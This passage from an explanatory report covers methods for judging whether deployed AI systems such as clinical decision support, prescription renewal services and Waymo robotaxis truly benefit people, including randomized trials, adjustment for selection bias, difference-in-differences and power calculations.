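OpenAI funded the 2025 study, took part in the analysis, and presented the 16% and 13% reductions in errors as the results when it announced the work. A second trial, with funding from the Gates Foundation, then used patients' health as its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visit, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors decided which cases were treatment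 failures. Treatment failures included cases where the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency care, suffered harm from a missed diagnosis, or died.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that patients benefited.

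Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story from the US broadcaster NPR, reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures" but notes that it wasn't statistically significant. The decrease appears only after adjustment. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, which readers of the 23% figure would probably not guess. Adjusting was still reasonable because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it.

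The family doctors again preferred the AI group's records, and the odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher for that group. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports this improvement in its headline. But the researchers found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed a real effect. Even so, the results make it more plausible that part of the improvement was in the notes rather than in the care.

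Advice also has to change what clinicians do before it can help anyone. The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. A model newer than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but it would help little if clinicians didn't act on it.

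The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that checks notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Fourteen days may also be too short to see some benefits. One clinical officer said an alert prompted her to check a baby's heart, which led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. The benefit of finding it early might not appear for months or years. Without the alert, another clinician might have found the defect later, so her account alone doesn't show how much the alert helped the baby.

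On this evidence, AI Consult may help patients a little, and a large short-term benefit at these clinics is unlikely. Since the AI costs about four cents per patient, a small benefit could justify using it if the risks are also very small.

### When a process measure is good enough

Process measures are sometimes all an overseer can get. In the example above, the service really prevented 2.4 deaths a year per 10,000 patients. The first two phases of Doctronic's pilot cover 1,250 patients. At the same rate, the service would prevent about 0.3 deaths a year among them, which is too few for a study of that size to detect.

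A process measure can adequately stand in for a health outcome if randomized trials in similar patients have shown that changing the process changes the outcome by a predictable amount. The ideal evidence is a set of trials of similar services in which larger gains in the process reliably led to larger gains in health. A correlation between the measure and health isn't enough, because in the Coronary Drug Project, patients who took their pills regularly were less likely to die even if the pills were placebos.

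The service must also have no important effects on health that the measure leaves out. Doctors used to prescribe drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in some heart attack survivors, because they regarded these heartbeats as a sign of danger. According to Relias Media, a trial called CAST showed that two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. The drugs reduced the extra heartbeats but harmed patients in another way. A renewal service could likewise improve adherence while removing a check-up at which a doctor would have stopped or changed the medicine. Adherence would then be a misleading measure, because patients who kept taking an unsuitable drug would raise the score.

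How well a measure works also depends on the medicine. People with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within days if they run out of insulin, so preventing a gap in their supply is very likely to prevent harm. Missing a cholesterol drug for six days matters much less. A company that adds up "days without medicine prevented" across all its patients would count a day without insulin the same as a day without a cholesterol drug.

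For blood-pressure medicine, a pilot could measure patients' blood pressure as well as count renewals. Blood pressure is still a surrogate for strokes and deaths, but a much closer one than renewals, because it reflects whether patients take the pills and whether the pills work for them. A few hundred patients in each group could also be enough to detect a difference of a few points in blood pressure, whereas detecting a difference in deaths might take more than 100,000.

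## Why users and non-users differ

A pilot that measures adherence or blood pressure still needs people to compare its users with. The easiest group to find is patients who could have used the service and didn't, but those patients may have been different to begin with. In the notation introduced earlier, the gap between the two groups has two parts:

E[Y | user] − E[Y | non-user] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | user] + (E[Y(0) | user] − E[Y(0) | non-user])

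The first part is the effect on users. The part in brackets is selection bias, the gap that would have existed even if nobody had used the service. An evaluator who compares users with non-users sees only the total. A 14-point gap could mean that the service helped users by 14 points, or that it helped them by 20 points when they would otherwise have done 6 points worse than non-users.

It could also be no benefit at all. In this invented example, the service has no effect on anyone:

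| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Already reliable about medication | 80% | 40% |
| Reliable patients who stay adherent | 90% | 90% |
| Other patients who stay adherent | 55% | 55% |
| **All patients who stay adherent** | **83%** | **69%** |

The users' 83% is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 55%, and the non-users' 69% is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 55%. The whole gap arises because reliable people were more likely to sign up, much like the healthy-adherer effect in drug trials. Enrolling ten times as many patients would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

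### How selection enters an AI pilot

In the example, people choose whether to use the system, which is called self-selection. Someone who requests a renewal before the bottle is empty would probably have managed without the service, so comparing users like this with everyone else makes the service look better than it is. But people who have just lost their doctor or already run out of medication have the most reason to try it, and if they make up most of the users, the comparison makes the service look worse than it is. The company can't assume the bias runs in either direction without finding out why people signed up.

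Eligibility rules usually bias the comparison in the service's favour. A pilot may accept only stable patients on common medicines, and if the comparison group includes everyone with a prescription, the users will have fewer hospital admissions even if the service has no effect. Evaluators can fix this by applying the same rules to both groups, provided the records show who would have been excluded. That is harder when the AI rejects people because of answers they gave in the chat, since non-users never answered those questions.

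Escalation also makes the AI look more beneficial than it is if the company leaves escalated patients out of its results. Suppose the AI escalates 28% of requests, as Doctronic's did in its first five months, and that these are the harder cases. Suppose also that 90% of the simpler cases and 60% of the harder ones get their medicine on time, whoever handles them. The AI then makes no difference, but it appears to add 8 percentage points, because its own cases have a 90% success rate while similar patients elsewhere, simple and hard together, have about 82%. If the company instead compares the AI's cases with the escalated patients, whom doctors treated, the AI appears to add 30 points.

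Drop-out can bias results in either direction, but it often makes a service look better than it is. Suppose 200 people start using the service and 60 stop answering follow-up questions. If 80% of those who remain take their medicine properly but only 40% of those who left do, the company will report 80% when the true figure is 68%. The bias goes the other way if people leave because they found a regular doctor and are doing well. Following everyone, including those who left, through pharmacy records avoids much of the problem.

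### Adjusting for measured differences

If the evaluator in the first example knew which patients were reliable, any standard method would remove the false benefit. Matching, for example, would pair each user with an equally reliable non-user. Reliable users and non-users both have 90% adherence, and less reliable users and non-users both have 55%, so no gap would remain.

Weighting counts some non-users more heavily than others so that the group resembles the users. Each reliable non-user counts twice (80% ÷ 40%) and each of the others counts as one third (20% ÷ 60%). The weighted non-users then have 83% adherence, the same as the users. Regression fits an equation that predicts adherence from reliability and use of the service. The coefficient on use is the estimated effect, which here would be zero.

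Real patients differ in dozens of ways, and few will have an exact match. Analysts therefore often combine the characteristics into a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with those characteristics uses the service. They then match or weight patients using that score. "Doubly robust" methods combine a propensity score with a model of the outcome, and only one of the two has to be correct.

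All these methods assume unconfoundedness: among people with the same measured characteristics, users would have fared the same without the service, on average, as non-users. In practice, the data must include every characteristic that substantially affects both whether people use the service and how they fare. The methods also need overlap, meaning that both groups contain people of each kind. If every patient without a doctor uses the service, there are no similar non-users to compare them with.

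Adjusting for a poor measure of the right characteristic removes only part of the bias. Databases don't record whether a patient is reliable, so an evaluator might use on-time refills in the previous year instead. Suppose this correctly classifies 80% of the reliable patients and 80% of the others. Matching on it would reduce the false benefit from 14 points to about 9. Nearly two-thirds of the bias would remain, even though the company could truthfully say that it had adjusted for past adherence.

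### A test against randomized results

Evaluators usually can't check whether adjustment worked, because they don't know the true effect. Researchers can sometimes check by comparing an adjusted estimate with the result of a randomized experiment on the same question. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) calls this benchmarking.

In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026), who both work at Microsoft, use data from a new Windows feature that the company released in two ways at once. In an observational sample of 445,286 devices, 4.5% of owners had chosen to switch the feature on. In an experimental sample of 435,170 devices, Microsoft switched it on for a randomly chosen 2.6%. Both samples cover the same two weeks of December 2022.

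The researchers measured one outcome that the feature was designed to change and one general measure of performance. To publish the data, Microsoft disguised what the outcomes were, so a rise is not necessarily an improvement.

| | General outcome | Targeted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Devices with the feature minus those without, by owners' choice | +1.21 | −53 points |
| The same comparison after adjustment | +0.21 | −54 points |
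| Effect estimated from the experiment | +0.21 | −43 points |

For the general outcome, the simple comparison gave an estimate nearly six times too large, and adjustment removed the error. Owners who opted in used their devices much more, and 69% of their devices were classed as highly engaged, compared with 45% of other owners' devices. Heavy use also affected performance, but the researchers could account for it because they had detailed usage data.

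They also had to make good technical choices. They dropped the third of devices with the least overlap, mostly ones whose owners were very unlikely to opt in. After that, regression, matching, weighting and two other methods all gave estimates consistent with the experiment. The worst models for predicting opting in and performance left as much bias as no adjustment at all, and one model with default settings gave an estimate of −55 because a few devices received enormous weights.

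The exact match at 0.21 is partly luck, since the experiment's 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.36. The experiment's assignment may also not have been entirely random. Of the roughly 11,500 devices that Microsoft chose for the feature, 49.5% were highly engaged, compared with 44.9% of the rest, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large with so many devices. The researchers' adjustment halved the experiment's unadjusted difference of 0.43, so some of the agreement may come from adjusting both samples in the same way.

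Every method overstated the effect on the targeted outcome by about a quarter, and the adjusted estimates were hardly better than the simple comparison. Young and Dillon suspect that something unmeasured affected both who opted in and this outcome. There was a warning sign even without the experiment, because the measured characteristics predicted the outcome barely better than guessing among devices whose owners had opted in.

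This failure matters more to an overseer than the success, because benefit claims are usually about the outcome a product targets. People may look for a product because they have the problem it is meant to solve, and standard records of age, location and past use may not capture that. The same difficulty arises with a renewal service if it attracts people who find renewals unusually hard or easy.

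The adjusted data still showed correctly which kinds of device the feature affected most and least, although they overstated the effect in every group. An evaluator might therefore trust an adjusted comparison more readily to show which patients gain most from a service than to show how much they gain.

Young and Dillon also reanalysed a classic dataset on a job training programme that raised participants' earnings by about $1,770 in a randomized trial. With one national survey as the comparison group, their estimates ranged from about $1,100 to $2,400. With another, they estimated by matching that the programme had reduced earnings by nearly $1,300. The trainees had little in common with people in either survey, so the estimates depended heavily on the comparison group and method.

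### Checking for what was not measured

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to change the conclusion. A common version is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017. It starts from the risk ratio (RR), which is the outcome rate among users divided by the rate among non-users:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the adherence example, RR is 83 ÷ 69 = 1.20, so the E-value is about 1.7. An unmeasured factor could explain the whole gap if it were 1.7 times as common among users and made people 1.7 times as likely to stay adherent. Reliability makes adherence only 1.64 times as likely, but it is 2 times as common among users, so it can still explain the whole gap. An E-value of 1.7 should worry an overseer, because ordinary differences between people are often that strong.

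The E-value also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. If the evaluator counts patients who lapsed (31% of non-users and 17% of users) instead of those who stayed adherent, the E-value rises to about 3, even though the data and the true effect of zero are the same. A company that reports only the larger figure would make its evidence look much stronger.

Sensitivity analysis was misleading in the Microsoft data. Young and Dillon used a related method and found that an unmeasured factor would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both opting in and the targeted outcome to reduce the effect to zero. This made the estimate look very robust, but it was 11 points too large. For the general outcome, a factor explaining 1.3% would have been enough, yet that estimate was right.

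The method was designed to test whether the targeted effect was zero, and it correctly indicated that it wasn't. To check the size of a benefit, Young and Dillon recommend testing against other values, such as the cost of the treatment. If the renewal service had to raise adherence by a tenth to justify its risks, an unmeasured factor with a strength of 1.4, instead of 1.7, could undermine the case for it.

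Evaluators can also check a negative-control outcome, which the system can't have affected but the suspected confounding would. For example, they could compare how many users and non-users had a flu vaccination in the winter before the renewal service launched. If the rates are 70% for users and 55% for non-users, even after adjustment, the users are probably still more health-conscious. Equal rates would suggest that the groups are similarly health-conscious, but users might still differ in other ways, such as having milder heart disease.

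Young and Dillon ran a similar check by comparing devices without the feature in their two samples. They found no difference in either outcome, which suggests the samples were comparable. The check couldn't detect what was unusual about owners who opted in, because it excluded their devices.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has one of the most thorough adjusted comparisons for any deployed AI system. Through June 2026, Waymo counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers.

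As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out, dividing crashes by miles doesn't by itself make such a comparison valid. Some miles are more dangerous than others, and Waymo decides where its cars drive. The company makes three main adjustments:

- **Place.** It uses human crash data from the counties where it operates, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. The human rate comes to 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a national average would be a poor comparator.
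- **Road type.** It removes freeways from the human crashes and mileage.
- **Under-reporting.** Waymo has to report every injury crash, but an estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes never reach the police. The company raises the human rate to allow for this.

The third adjustment is the easiest to suspect of favoring Waymo, but Waymo's advantage doesn't depend on it. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This may understate Waymo's benefit, since crash rates are higher late at night and Waymo has a larger share of its crashes in the dark than human drivers do.

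Waymo runs this analysis itself but publishes the crash list and mileage so others can check it. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did so for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, using about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. To account for under-reporting, they read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, rather than adding unreported human crashes as Waymo does. They found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers.

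The results for San Francisco show how much a benchmark can vary. Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there. They put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's estimate of the human rate. Their estimate is probably lower mainly because they averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts its cars use most, and because they didn't add unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is still 47% below the human rate of 1.27. This comparison is unfavorable to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never report.

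In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said it was unfair to compare driving on slow city streets with human driving in general. Waymo's benchmark largely addresses this by using local data that excludes freeways. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that comparing Waymo with human drivers on similar streets helps Waymo, because San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the national average.

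Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University raises a better objection, which is that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven with nobody in the car, so there are no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much this matters using crashes from all driverless operators. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human crashes, 28% of the driverless crashes, and 44% of the driverless crashes where the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in severity. That share can't be subtracted from Waymo's 82% reduction, because Jang measured how often a crash hurts someone, not how often crashes happen. Looking only at occupied cars also introduces a new selection problem, since paid trips may differ from empty ones in route, speed and time of day.

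Waymo and The Argument answer this well by pointing out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82% less common, without correcting for under-reporting. Empty cars therefore can't explain most of the safety gain. They may still be a real part of it, since a crash that injures nobody is better for the public, whatever the reason.

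Other critics object to comparing self-driving cars with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* reports that Koopman would prefer a "careful and competent" driver as the standard. Nobody has good data on how many miles such people drive, but insurance claims allow a comparison with drivers of newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features. The average driver is the more relevant comparison for a city deciding whether to allow self-driving cars, because banning the cars wouldn't make human drivers careful.

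The human crash rate is 5.6 times Waymo's, which gives an E-value of about 10.7. After the adjustments for place and road type, it is hard to think of a remaining difference strong enough to explain a gap that large. The E-value doesn't cover errors in counting crashes, but the airbag figures and the independent study make a large counting error unlikely.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Zipper reports a calculation that Waymo's death rate was higher than the human average, based on two fatal crashes in 127 million miles. The Argument objects that this counts a whole death against Waymo for each crash involving several vehicles, while the human figure divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles. It estimates that human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, which would make Waymo slightly better. Two crashes are too few to settle the matter. Koopman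 told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that doing so would take a billion miles.

Even a perfect per-mile comparison would leave out what passengers would have done without the service. Some would have driven or taken a taxi, but others would have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home, so their rides add traffic. On Waymo's figures, its cars reduce injury crashes overall only if at least 18% of their miles, including those driven without passengers, replace miles that people would have driven on similar streets (0.67 ÷ 3.77). The true share is probably well above that, but it can't be determined from crash reports.

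## Study designs that supply the missing comparison

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is so large that it would still show up if the comparison were off by a fair amount. Most AI services will have smaller benefits, and self-selection can easily hide a small benefit or make one appear where there is none. Evaluators can often get a better comparison from the way a company introduces its system, for example by comparing early users with people who had to wait for access.

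The UK government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) distinguishes benefits management, which defines and tracks the benefits a project should bring, from evaluation, which establishes how much of the change the project caused. Evaluation designs differ mainly in their assumptions about what would have happened without the project, and the weakest designs rely most heavily on such assumptions.

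### Before-and-after comparisons

A before-and-after comparison, like the earlier example of a clinic's waiting times, attributes the whole change since launch to the system. Evaluations of health AI have relied heavily on this design. Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts from a patient's records whether they are about to become seriously ill. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that most studies of such warning systems have provided only associations or before-and-after comparisons.

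One common cause of false benefits is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose every patient is late with one refill in five by chance, and people sign up for an AI renewal service just after a late one. All of them were late before they joined and 20% will be late next time, so the company can report that late refills fell from 100% to 20% even though its service changed nothing.

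*Together in Care*, a study of an enhanced meal delivery service for older people with heart and lung disease, compared 142 hospital admissions in the three months before enrolment with 37 in the three months after. But each of the roughly 84 patients joined after a hospital stay, so about 84 of the earlier admissions were the stays that brought them into the study. The 37 also appears to be the number of patients readmitted, not the number of admissions. Ten patients died during the follow-up. Emergency visits that didn't lead to admission rose from 41 to 122.

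A randomized trial in Camden, New Jersey, shows how much the share of patients admitted to hospital can fall without the programme's help. The Camden Coalition gave intensive support to people who had been in hospital at least twice in six months. *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings*, a systematic review, reports that the 800-patient trial found no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days. About 62% of patients in each group were readmitted. Since all of them had been in hospital during the previous six months, a before-and-after comparison of the supported group alone would have shown a fall of about 38 percentage points.

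Companies often use predictive models to choose the patients at highest risk for a pilot. In *An intervention to improve care and reduce costs for high-risk patients*, Raven, Doran and colleagues (2011) used a predictive algorithm to choose patients and compared their use of health care before and after the programme. Some of those patients would probably have had a better year even without the programme, so the comparison could overstate its benefit.

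A short pilot can overstate or understate a chatbot's benefits because it mostly measures how people use the chatbot while it is new. In the first month, they may use it often out of curiosity, or use it badly until they learn how.

### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series uses repeated measurements from before the launch to project what would have happened without the system. The estimated effect is the observed outcome minus the projection. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, illustrate the need for a projection with an organisation whose results were already improving before it introduced an AI system. Its results were better after the launch than before, but worse than if the earlier trend had continued.

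Suppose the share of a clinic's patients who renew on time rises by one percentage point a month, from 70% in January to 81% in December. The clinic then launches an AI service, and the share is 84% in every month of the following year.

| | Average share renewing on time |
|---|---|
| Year before launch | 75.5% |
| Year after launch | 84% |
| Year after launch, if the trend had continued | 87.5% |

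The before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 8.5 points, while the time series shows a loss of 3.5. The time series is right only if the trend would have continued, but no share can exceed 100%, and improvement often slows as the easy gains run out. If on-time renewals would have levelled off at 84% anyway, the service had no effect.

The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026) points out that the design also needs a clear launch date. A pilot that starts with 250 patients and gradually adds more has no single date on which a state's results should change. Other events can also happen close to the launch. Frontier Economics describes an imaginary government department that overhauls its website two months before adding an AI chatbot. Users' satisfaction improves faster after the chatbot arrives, and the evaluators conclude that the chatbot contributed more than the overhaul, although people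 may have taken two months to notice that the website was better.

Wilder and Zhou therefore ask researchers to report at least the trend before launch and any change in who uses the service. A company can easily provide both, and an overseer could require them in every benefit report.

### Target trial emulation

If records also cover people who didn't use the system, an evaluator can imitate a randomized trial. The evaluator first writes down the ideal trial, as Hernán and colleagues advise, and then applies its rules to the existing records, including who is eligible, when follow-up starts and which group each person belongs to on that day. The evaluator then uses matching, weighting or regression to adjust for measured differences between the groups.

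The choice of start date can create an apparent benefit. Suppose 2% of patients go into hospital each month and the AI service makes no difference. A company counts people as users only once they have renewed twice, which takes three months, and leaves out anyone who went into hospital before then. Over a year, 16.6% of its users are admitted, because only admissions in the last nine months count. The figure for non-users is 21.5% because the company counts their admissions over all 12 months, so the service appears to prevent more than a fifth of admissions.

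An emulated trial avoids this by starting everyone's follow-up at the same point, such as 14 days before a prescription runs out. Unmeasured self-selection can still bias the result.

### Difference-in-differences

A difference-in-differences study compares how much the outcome changes in two groups:

effect = (change in the group with the system) − (change in the group without it)

If on-time renewals rise from 70% to 80% at clinics with an AI service and from 74% to 79% at other clinics, the estimated effect is 10 − 5 = 5 percentage points. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes they would have changed by the same amount without the AI.

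Frontier Economics works through an imaginary case in which 300 of England's roughly 6,000 general practices volunteer to pilot an AI system that warns doctors when a patient with chronic lung disease seems to be getting worse. Practices with sicker patients may be keener to volunteer, so the evaluators match pilot patients with similar patients elsewhere and compare how hospital admissions change in each group. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of any stable difference between the practices, such as location. It doesn't correct for practices volunteering because they had just had a bad winter, since their admissions would probably have fallen faster than other practices' anyway. The method assumes that admissions in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system. Similar trends over several earlier years make that assumption more believable but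 can't prove it.

A company that launches its system everywhere at once loses this comparison. *When Less Is More* (2026) examines a firm that first gave all its employees a target of 200 queries to an AI assistant. Because no employees were left without the target to compare them with, the researchers treat what happened next as purely descriptive. Branches later moved to a lower target of 100 at different times, which let the researchers compare employees in branches that had switched with those in branches that hadn't yet.

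When a launch is staggered, standard regressions can use early branches as the comparison for later ones. If the effect in the early branches is still growing, the later branches will seem to benefit less than they do. Newer methods avoid this bias by comparing each branch only with branches that don't have the system yet.

The design is weakest when people choose their own start date. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) followed programmers who took up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A test that set their adoption dates a year too early found no effect, which is reassuring, and adjusting for past activity didn't change the results. But neither check can rule out that programmers adopted the agent because they were about to start a different kind of project. Similarly, a patient may sign up for AI renewals in the month their doctor retires.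 The paper suggests using price changes, eligibility cut-offs and launches that vary by region, none of which the programmers would control.

### Regression discontinuity

A regression discontinuity study uses an eligibility cut-off. Suppose a state allowed AI renewals only for patients who live more than 20 miles from a primary care clinic. People who live 19 and 21 miles away are probably similar, so a jump in on-time renewals at 20 miles would most likely come from the service. The evaluator fits a line to the outcomes on each side and measures the gap between the lines at the cut-off.

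This comparison fails if something else changes at the cutoff. An age limit of 65 would be a poor choice in the United States because most people become eligible for Medicare at that age. The comparison also fails if people can choose which side of the cutoff they are on, as they could if eligibility depended on what they told the chatbot.

Even with a valid cut-off, the comparison measures the effect only for people near the cut-off, who may be a small part of the pilot. That would be a serious limitation in the example, because the state presumably cares most about patients who live 80 miles from a clinic.

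### Ways to randomize a pilot

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody has measured. Frontier Economics suggests randomizing access to an AI system, the timing of access, or encouragement to use it. Companies deliver AI digitally, so they can usually control who gets it and when.

A lottery suits a pilot with limited places. If 2,500 people apply for 1,250 places, the company draws names, and the evaluator compares all the winners with all the losers, including winners who never use the service. The evaluator should take outcomes for both groups from pharmacy records, since losers have little reason to answer the company's surveys. The result holds for the kind of people who apply. If many losers sign up with a rival AI service, the comparison will understate the benefit over ordinary care.

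The same approach can test part of a service. In Utah, the company could randomly choose which renewals a doctor checks before they go to the pharmacy and which afterwards. That would supply the comparison needed to judge the state's waiver.

Randomization doesn't make up for a poor outcome measure. In another of Frontier Economics' hypothetical cases, randomly chosen grant officers use AI to detect fraud and reject 10% of 20,000 applications, while other officers reject 5% of a similar number. Appeals overturn the same proportion of rejections in both groups, and the evaluators conclude that the AI didn't lead to more wrongful rejections. But the officers with AI reject 2,000 applications and the others about 1,000, so if appeals overturn 10% of rejections in each group, the AI group makes 200 known mistakes and the other group about 100.

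A waiting-list design gives everyone the system eventually and randomizes only when they get it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors in the control group introduced their AI tools one term later. Two instructors in the treatment group never introduced theirs. One analysis excluded their classes, which could bias the result if those classes were unusual. Another included them and used the random assignment to adjust for the missing tools.

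The clean comparison ends when the control group gets the system, so a three-month waiting list can't show the system's effects after a year. People on the list may also put off calling their clinic because they expect the AI service soon, which would make the service look better than it is.

A stepped rollout, or stepped-wedge trial, introduces the system to whole clinics or wards in random order until all have it. Wilder and Zhou recommend randomizing groups when evaluators can't confine a system to particular individuals. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* describes a stepped-wedge study of Epic's warning model in six units of a 605-bed hospital. Because more units have the system in later months, the analysis has to separate the system's effect from any general trend over time. Doctors at this hospital see patients in many units, so they could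 carry habits learned from the alerts into units that don't have the system yet.

Randomizing groups also takes more patients, because people treated at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. If each clinic has 100 patients and 2% of the variation in outcomes is between clinics, an ordinary trial that randomizes clinics needs about three times as many patients as one that randomizes individuals (1 + 99 × 0.02 ≈ 3).

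### Randomized encouragement

If anyone can already use a system, an evaluator can randomly choose who gets encouragement to try it. Suppose a state texts half of its eligible patients about an AI renewal service. Of those who get the text, 60% use the service, compared with 20% of the others, and adherence is 3 points higher in the group that got the text. Then

effect on people whom the text moved to use the service = 3 ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 7.5 points

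Economists call the text an instrumental variable. As *Design-based nested instrumental variable analysis* (2025) explains, this method estimates the effect only for "compliers", here the 40% of people who use the service only if they get the text. It doesn't measure the effect on the 20% who would have used the service anyway. It also assumes that the text doesn't put anyone off using the service.

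The division magnifies any error. A margin of error of 2 points on the 3-point difference becomes 5 points on the 7.5-point estimate. The method also assumes that the text works only by getting people to use the service. If the text also reminds some of them to call their clinic, and those calls account for 1 of the 3 points, the service's true effect on compliers is 5 points.

AI tools can break this assumption in less obvious ways. For *Generative AI in Action* (2026), Alibaba gave randomly chosen customer service agents an AI assistant, and the researchers used this random assignment to estimate the effect of using the assistant. They had to consider whether having the assistant might change how agents worked even when they ignored its suggestions.

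An AI tool can also affect people who don't use it. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants negotiated in groups of three, and 28% to 38% of those with access to an AI tool never used it to make a proposal. Dividing the effect of access by the share who did would make the effect of use about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. But this assumes that access has no effect on players who ignore the tool, which may not hold because their opponents may be using it.

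The distinction matters less when nearly everyone complies. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) used a government's random assignment of health facilities to estimate the effect of following an AI system's recommendations. Assignment raised the measure of compliance by 0.89, so dividing the effect of assignment by that figure changes the estimate by only about 12%.

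Analyses that set aside the random comparison need more caution. After the disappointing Camden trial, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, found that patients who engaged more with the programme had fewer readmissions. They concluded that the original analysis had missed a benefit. They may be right, but patients without a stable home or a telephone found it harder to take part, and those problems could also put people in hospital.

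### How many people a study needs

Even a perfectly randomized pilot can be too small to be useful. For an outcome that each person either has or doesn't have, the usual approximation is

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares with the outcome in the two groups. The 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (its power) at the usual 5% significance level.

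| Change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Adherence rises from 70% to 80% | 290 |
| Adherence rises from 70% to 75% | 1,250 |
| Adherence rises from 70% to 72% | 8,100 |
| Share with an emergency visit falls from 5% to 4% | 6,700 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so low uptake calls for a much larger study. If a service raises its users' adherence by 5 points but only 40% of the people offered it become users, the effect of the offer is 2 points. The study then needs about 8,100 people in each group instead of 1,250.

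Suppose a company had split 250 people, the original size of Doctronic's Phase One, evenly between its AI service and usual care, and the service had raised adherence by 5 percentage points. The study would have had only about a 14% chance of finding a statistically significant effect, because the observed gain would have had to be at least about 11 points, more than twice the true gain. An overseer who saw only the pilots of this size that found significant effects would greatly overestimate how much such services raise adherence.

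The UK government advises evaluators to calculate and publish a study's power, and to aim for higher power when missing an effect would have serious consequences. Wilder and Zhou argue that claims from small pilots should mainly concern what such pilots can show, such as whether people can use the system and what goes wrong in practice. Learning these things is a good reason to run a pilot of 250 people, but it doesn't establish a benefit.

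### What researchers have learned from human uplift studies

Researchers often use the term "human uplift studies" for experiments on how AI changes people's performance. Some measure dangers, such as whether a chatbot helps people carry out cyberattacks, but the same method can measure benefits. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the interviews with 16 practitioners mentioned earlier.

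Fifteen of the 16 studies were randomized, but the median study had only 110 participants. With 55 people in each group, a study can reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 75%, but will usually miss a much smaller one.

Keeping AI away from the control group is difficult because participants can open another chatbot, whereas control patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. If they do, the AI will seem less useful than it is. Some researchers block websites or hand out restricted laptops. Others offer an amnesty afterwards, so that participants can admit to cheating and the researchers can exclude their data. But excluding them can bring back selection bias if the people who cheated were those who found the task hardest.

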